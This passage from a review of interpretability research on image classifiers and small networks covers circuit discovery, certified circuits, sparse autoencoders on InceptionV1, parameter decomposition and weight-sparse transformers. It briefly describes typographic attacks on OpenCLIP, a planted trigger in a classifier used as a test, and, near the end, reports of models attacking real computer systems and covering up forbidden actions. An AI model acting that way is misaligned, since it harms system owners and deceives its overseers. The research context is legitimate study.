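Successful attacks fell sharply partly because the researchers chose an intervention strong enough to reduce them by 90 percent. Accuracy on clean pictures is a more informative measure. It fell by just over one percentage point when the intervention targeted text placed on the picture, and by about seven when it targeted text around the border. Intervening on the same number of edges outside the circuit reduced successful attacks only once the model's general accuracy had begun to collapse, so the circuit does contain something specific to text.

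The evidence from a second task is weaker. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for weapons to stop the model from matching harmless pictures to captions with inserted words such as "rifle". The rate of these matches fell from 11.7 percent to about 5 percent, but intervening on random edges also lowered it to about 9 percent, so roughly 40 percent of the improvement would have come from disturbing any set of edges of that size.

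### Different pictures, different circuits

The circuit that a program finds for a class depends on which images of that class it uses. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. They measured the similarity of two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one, and typically got 0.6 to 0.8. Two 100-edge circuits with a similarity of 0.6 have 75 edges in common. The edges that varied most came from attention heads, and larger samples gave more consistent circuits.

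Żukowska and colleagues think this reflects real redundancy, with several overlapping sets of edges that can perform the same function. They suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits. The search itself probably adds to the variation, because an early choice between two similar edges affects every later choice. Either way, a single run finds only one of several plausible zebra circuits.

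In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on the sample. Their method works with any search program. In the main vision experiments, they applied it to ResNet-101, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, using a program that scores 3,840 neurons and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They started with 50 pictures of a class, dropped each with 60 percent probability, and ran the program on the rest. After 1,000 such runs, they kept the neurons that were reliably in the circuit more than 95 percent of the time. They left out neurons that were reliably absent and those on which the runs disagreed.

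Neurons without a clear decision were common. They made up to nearly 30 percent of the total in one test with 500 pictures per class. With 50 pictures and a stricter guarantee, the share rose to between 50 and 75 percent, though each run then used only a few pictures. For the class "digital watch", the undecided neurons mostly responded to hands and wrists, while those that were kept responded to dials and watch faces.

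The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose a neuron is in the circuit in 95 percent of runs and someone replaces one of the 50 pictures. In 60 percent of runs the program drops that picture anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40 percent of them. The neuron must therefore still be in the circuit in at least 55 percent of runs, which is a majority. Replacing two pictures could affect 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of runs, and the guarantee would fail. In general, it covers *r* changes as long as

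*p*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ,

where *p* is the probability of dropping a picture and τ is the required share of runs. In the main vision experiments, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single picture, with 99.9 percent confidence. With 1,000 pictures per class, Anani and colleagues could extend it to 59 changes.

They say the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" within this limit, which is slightly too strong. A neuron that fell to 55 percent of runs would no longer pass the 95 percent threshold, so repeating the whole procedure could leave it out. The proof shows that a majority of runs would still include it. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the pixels, which Hadad and colleagues' method handles for small networks, and it doesn't establish that the circuit correctly describes how the network works.

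### Circuits that do better than the network

Certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the full ResNet-101 classified 78 percent of pictures correctly. The best ordinary circuits scored 83 percent with 70 percent of the neurons, and the best certified circuits scored 95 percent with 34 percent of the neurons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network scored 7 percent and the certified circuits scored 94 percent. On a vision transformer, the gains over ordinary circuits were only about two points or less.

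A circuit that gets 94 percent right where the network gets 7 percent isn't reproducing what the network does. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles. They also set all the neurons outside the circuit to zero, which removes much of the evidence for rival classes. *Dissecting sparse circuits* found the same effect earlier. As the method removed connections, the score rose to a median of 188 percent of the original network's, perhaps because the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing categories. If so, a circuit for one class leaves out these conflicts, which are part of how the network reaches its answer.

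Vi-CD is less open to this objection, because the edges outside its circuits carry ordinary activity from the altered picture, including any evidence for other classes in the background. But a high score on one class shows only that the circuit is enough to classify images of that class correctly.

### An explained part and an unexplained route

The handmade curve circuit and a Vi-CD circuit are both small parts of a network, but they differ greatly in how much they explain. People can say what each group of neurons in the curve circuit detects, explain why the weights between groups are positive or negative, and predict the response to a curve that is new to the network. But the circuit ends in an early layer, so it doesn't show how InceptionV1 uses curves to recognise a clock or a cup.

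A Vi-CD circuit runs from the image to the score for a class, but its nodes are large and unexplained. One MLP in ViT-B has about 4.7 million parameters, more than 90 times as many as the whole curve circuit and over ten times as many as the 512-neuron digit classifier. The circuit might show that a certain attention head influences a certain MLP, but not what information passes between them or what the MLP does with it. The typographic experiment worked even though no one knew how OpenCLIP processes written words.

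Researchers have only partly decomposed large image classifiers. They can explain the curve circuit almost completely, and for many classes they can find a small set of connections that is enough to produce the right answer. Nobody has yet explained every step from an image to its class. Żukowska and colleagues propose looking inside the edges of a circuit for the neurons that carry the most interpretable information. Each of those neurons would then need the kind of testing that took months for the ten curve detectors.

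## Do methods and findings from small networks carry over to large image classifiers?

Small networks would be worth studying even if they were harder to interpret than large ones, provided that something learned on them saved work later. A phenomenon such as superposition, a method, a particular circuit, or a standard of proof might carry over to a large image classifier. These possibilities need to be considered separately, because a method debugged on digits might work on photographs even if no feature of a digit network appears in InceptionV1. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, so it can show that an idea still holds in larger models, but not that it works on images.

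### Superposition in InceptionV1

*Toy Models of Superposition* used data whose features were chosen in advance, so the experimenters could see exactly which ones the small networks stored in superposition. Researchers studying InceptionV1 have to find its features before they can check which ones are in superposition.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five of the network's early layers, using two to eight times as many features as neurons. Some of the features were easier to describe than the neurons behind them. One feature responds to brightness gradients. The neuron that contributes most to it, which Olah's team had been unable to categorise, apparently takes part in many features, including brightness gradients at other angles and colour contrasts. Another neuron responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder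 split it into a detector for boundaries in general and one for the edges of fur.

The clearest result concerns curve detection, where the ten known curve neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover. Gorton ran computer-drawn curves at many angles through the network, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues had done for the neurons, and recorded how the autoencoder's features responded. Some features matched known neurons. Others responded most strongly at angles in the gaps, so anyone who examined the neurons one at a time would have missed them.

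InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split one of these neurons into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both directions. Gorton suspected the third was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that a setting the researcher picks influences how many features a neuron seems to contain.

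Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it presents examples rather than a survey. It doesn't report how well InceptionV1 classifies photographs when the autoencoders' reconstructions replace the real activity, so the features have been shown to be readable but not yet faithful. Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In two layers, Gorton at first trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. Gorton corrected this assumption after publication, because an autoencoder trained on a whole layer showed that many features spread across branches.

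Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with the five middle layers, using autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. Across these layers, the features in one branch mostly shifted from representing animals in a certain pose to representing particular kinds of animal. Bozoukov also traced a small circuit in which one feature for left-facing animals and another for right-facing animals feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which then feeds features for fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs.

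To find these links, Bozoukov removed the activity that best matched a feature, found the activity in the next layer that changed most, and looked up the most similar feature there. This method can show that one feature influences another, but not how much of the network's recognition of dogs depends on the link. The labels are also imprecise. Bozoukov describes the feature in the middle of the circuit once as animal faces and once as animals near the bottom of the picture. This account is much less precise than that of the curve circuit, whose weights Olah could write by hand.

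Finding interpretable combinations of neurons isn't enough to establish superposition. In the toy models, a network packs separate features together because it has too few neurons. But a curve at an angle between those of two curve detectors may activate both just because it resembles what each detects. The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder lists, so a long list isn't evidence that the network has that many.

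Cammarata disputes that superposition explains InceptionV1's mixed neurons, and thinks that a neuron spreads from one subject into neighbouring ones during training. Cammarata's example from language is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design, followed the least readable neurons as they developed, and saw them spread into related subjects in this way. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit like the car circuit in *Zoom In*.

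Gorton's fur-boundary neuron would fit either account. Superposition occurs in toy networks, but researchers again disagree about whether it explains most of the mixed neurons in InceptionV1.

### Methods that split up the weights

Gorton took sparse autoencoders from research on language models, not from work on digits. The eigenvector method for bilinear layers is a better test of whether methods from small image networks carry over, because Pearce and colleagues developed it largely on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Dooms and colleagues extended it to a three-layer network for house numbers in street photographs. Neither group's image experiments go further, so they don't show whether the method works on ImageNet.

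Depth would probably be the main obstacle. In a network with a width of 300 and 22 layers, the depth of InceptionV1, Pearce and colleagues' tree would have about 3 × 10⁵⁴ eigenvectors at the bottom. The algorithm by Dooms and colleagues avoids the tree, but their network was easy to interpret partly because its early layers behaved almost linearly, which may not be true of a good photograph classifier. The classifier would also have to be trained with bilinear layers.

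Parameter decomposition also starts from the weights, and it works on ordinary networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that splits all of a network's parameters into components. The components must add up to the original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Each component contains as many numbers as the network has parameters, so the method uses a lot of memory. A thousand components of InceptionV1 would take 6.6 billion numbers.

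*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the storage each component needs by splitting each table of weights into pieces of the form *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each piece takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried this method on a toy transformer and on part of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied an improved version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about ten times as many as InceptionV1.

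For each input, a helper network gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. If its importance is 0, *m* can take any value, so the method may remove the piece completely, partly or not at all. Training pushes the model's output to stay the same in all these cases.

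The earlier version picked *r* at random, while the new one searches for the values that do the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. But removing only one changes the output by 5, and a worst-case search would find this. The model evidently uses both pieces, even though their effects cancel.

The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as features from competing methods, and less prone to splitting one feature into several. Some showed how attention heads share a computation. The researchers also used the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. But the helper network is an eight-layer transformer with about 400 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which makes it six times the size of the model it helps to explain.

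In principle the method works on any network design, including convolutional networks, whose filters are also tables of weights. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) applies a related method to MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image classifier with about 2.5 million parameters in its standard form. This related method looks for directions in the weights along which a small change would affect the outputs for some inputs but not for most others. The paper shows the images most affected by ten of the researchers' favourite subnetworks. Because these ten were hand-picked, they are weak evidence about the rest, and the researchers claim only that their circuits in real models show promise. They also warn that predictions from small changes may fail for larger ones.

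### Training with most weights at zero

Another option is to train a network to be easier to decompose. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has very few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

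To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

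The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested lists. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols only 0.02, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a very long nested list as if it were a single list. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. They had therefore learned something about ordinary networks from an unusually readable one, which is the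 kind of transfer that people hope for from MNIST.

When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and more interpretable. The wider network had more neurons with fewer connections each. In these experiments, the circuits became simpler because connections were limited, and limiting neurons as well would have made them harder to interpret, so a smaller network is not necessarily easier to decompose.

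Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers haven't scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

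To apply their approach to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect, and both results are preliminary.

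A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can explain individual weights. They could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but mostly couldn't explain the weights in ordinary models, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

None of this work involved images. InceptionV1 has only 6.6 million parameters, so the size at which sparse language models become hard to interpret wouldn't rule out a sparse image classifier like it, although the compute needed for training might be a problem. The most similar vision research uses different methods. Liu, Gan and Tegmark penalized long connections while training their MNIST network, and *Dissecting sparse circuits* removed connections from image classifiers after ordinary training. The second method can find a small circuit for a category,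 but it does nothing during training to keep the network's concepts separate.

### Do the same features turn up again?

If large networks contained the same features and circuits as small ones, researchers could recognise them instead of working them out again. Curve detectors are the best candidate for a shared feature, because Olah and colleagues found them in several architectures and in networks trained on two photo datasets.

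Network size seems to affect which features form, even when the data stay the same. The eigenvectors of Pearce and colleagues' narrow digit network matched those of their wide one only loosely, and Cammarata's small networks had a general car neuron where the large ones had many specific car neurons. Someone who had studied a small network would know what subject to look for in a large one, but not how the large one divides that subject into features.

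Measurements from one network may not hold at other sizes either. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a large language model they tested raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. But inneratom-ai's comparison showed that this share depends on the model's size.

The features found in MNIST networks so far don't look much like InceptionV1's curve detectors. An eigenvector for the digit 5 responds to the top stroke at a particular position. InceptionV1 applies the same curve detector at every position in a photograph, and builds it from edge and line detectors in earlier layers. Convolution explains part of this difference, since a fully connected network has to learn a separate copy of a feature for each position.

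A convolutional digit classifier would make a fairer comparison. Casper's network was convolutional, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained only its last hidden layer, and any curve detectors would probably be in earlier layers. One could look for them by running Gorton's drawn curves through the network and plotting each neuron's response against the curve's angle. Neither the work on Casper's network nor Pearce and colleagues' experiments included this test, so they don't show whether anything in an MNIST network recurs in an ImageNet one.

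| What might carry over | Furthest result in image networks | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Autoencoders split mixed neurons in InceptionV1 | Whether the network packs unrelated features together for lack of room |
| Eigenvectors of bilinear layers | Three-layer network for house numbers | Whether the method works on ImageNet |
| Parameter decomposition | Selected subnetworks of MobileNetV3-Small | Whether the parts together explain a whole classifier |
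| Curve detectors | Several networks trained on photographs | Whether they also form on MNIST |

### Known answers and toy problems

Casper wanted harder problems with known answers. In many interpretability studies, the researchers choose the problem, propose the explanation and judge whether it is convincing. Casper hid the labelling rule from the solvers, so someone else could check whether their explanation was correct.

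This standard of proof doesn't depend on the size of a network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a trigger in a house-number classifier, and researchers could do the same with an ImageNet model. Finding the trigger would show that a method can detect one mechanism among thousands, though it wouldn't explain the other mechanisms.

For most mechanisms in a large network, there is no known correct answer to check a decomposition against. Parameter decomposition has recovered planted mechanisms from toy models, but nobody knows the true mechanisms of the language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A footnote in that paper adds that the existence of such mechanisms outside toy networks is itself a philosophical assumption. If they don't exist there, recovering mechanisms from toy models is a different problem from decomposing a large network.

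*The pea the mouse and the LLM* defends small experiments against the objection that they may not apply to large language models. It tells the story of Judah Folkman, who found two drugs that cured cancer in laboratory mice. When a reporter asked what this meant, Folkman said that if you are a mouse with cancer, "we can probably cure you." Doctors now use the same kind of therapy on people. The story is a good defence of reporting mouse results as mouse results, but a weaker argument for expecting any particular result to transfer, since people tell it because the therapy worked.

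In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, the first author of the work on sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues, among other reasons, that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. Gao also thinks the field is making good progress towards simpler circuits that pass strict tests. But it was a reader commenting on the essay who proposed going back to one-layer models and fully understanding them before moving on to two layers and four.

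That plan would give each stage a firm foundation and stop people from mistaking a partial explanation for a complete one. But the early stages may be very hard. ARC still doesn't understand a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, so fully understanding such networks before moving on might take a long time. The plan also assumes that models get harder to understand as they grow, and the sparse transformers are a counterexample in at least one respect. Gao and colleagues would instead like to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and use them as guides to what to look for in ordinary models.

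Researchers have so far taken the strictest tests of explanations furthest on small networks. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied causal scrubbing to a whole hidden layer of Casper's MNIST network. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by fixing the other parts of the network at their average values, and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The MNIST work is an example of how thoroughly to check an explanation, although it doesn't show what a larger classifier computes.

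### The large labs change their priorities

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. They wanted to choose problems where their skills gave them an advantage and to measure progress by experiment.

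Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years its main goal had been to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on broader studies of how models think. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while developing tools that translate internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

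Much of Lindsey's case is that work on large language models is urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss what a model is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These are reasons to work on large language models now, whether or not full decomposition is eventually possible, but they aren't evidence that methods from small image networks fail on large ones.

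They do make MNIST less useful to these teams. Researchers can use a digit classifier to test whether a method recovers a planted rule or accounts for every weight, but the classifier has no hidden plans or motives for a monitor to detect.
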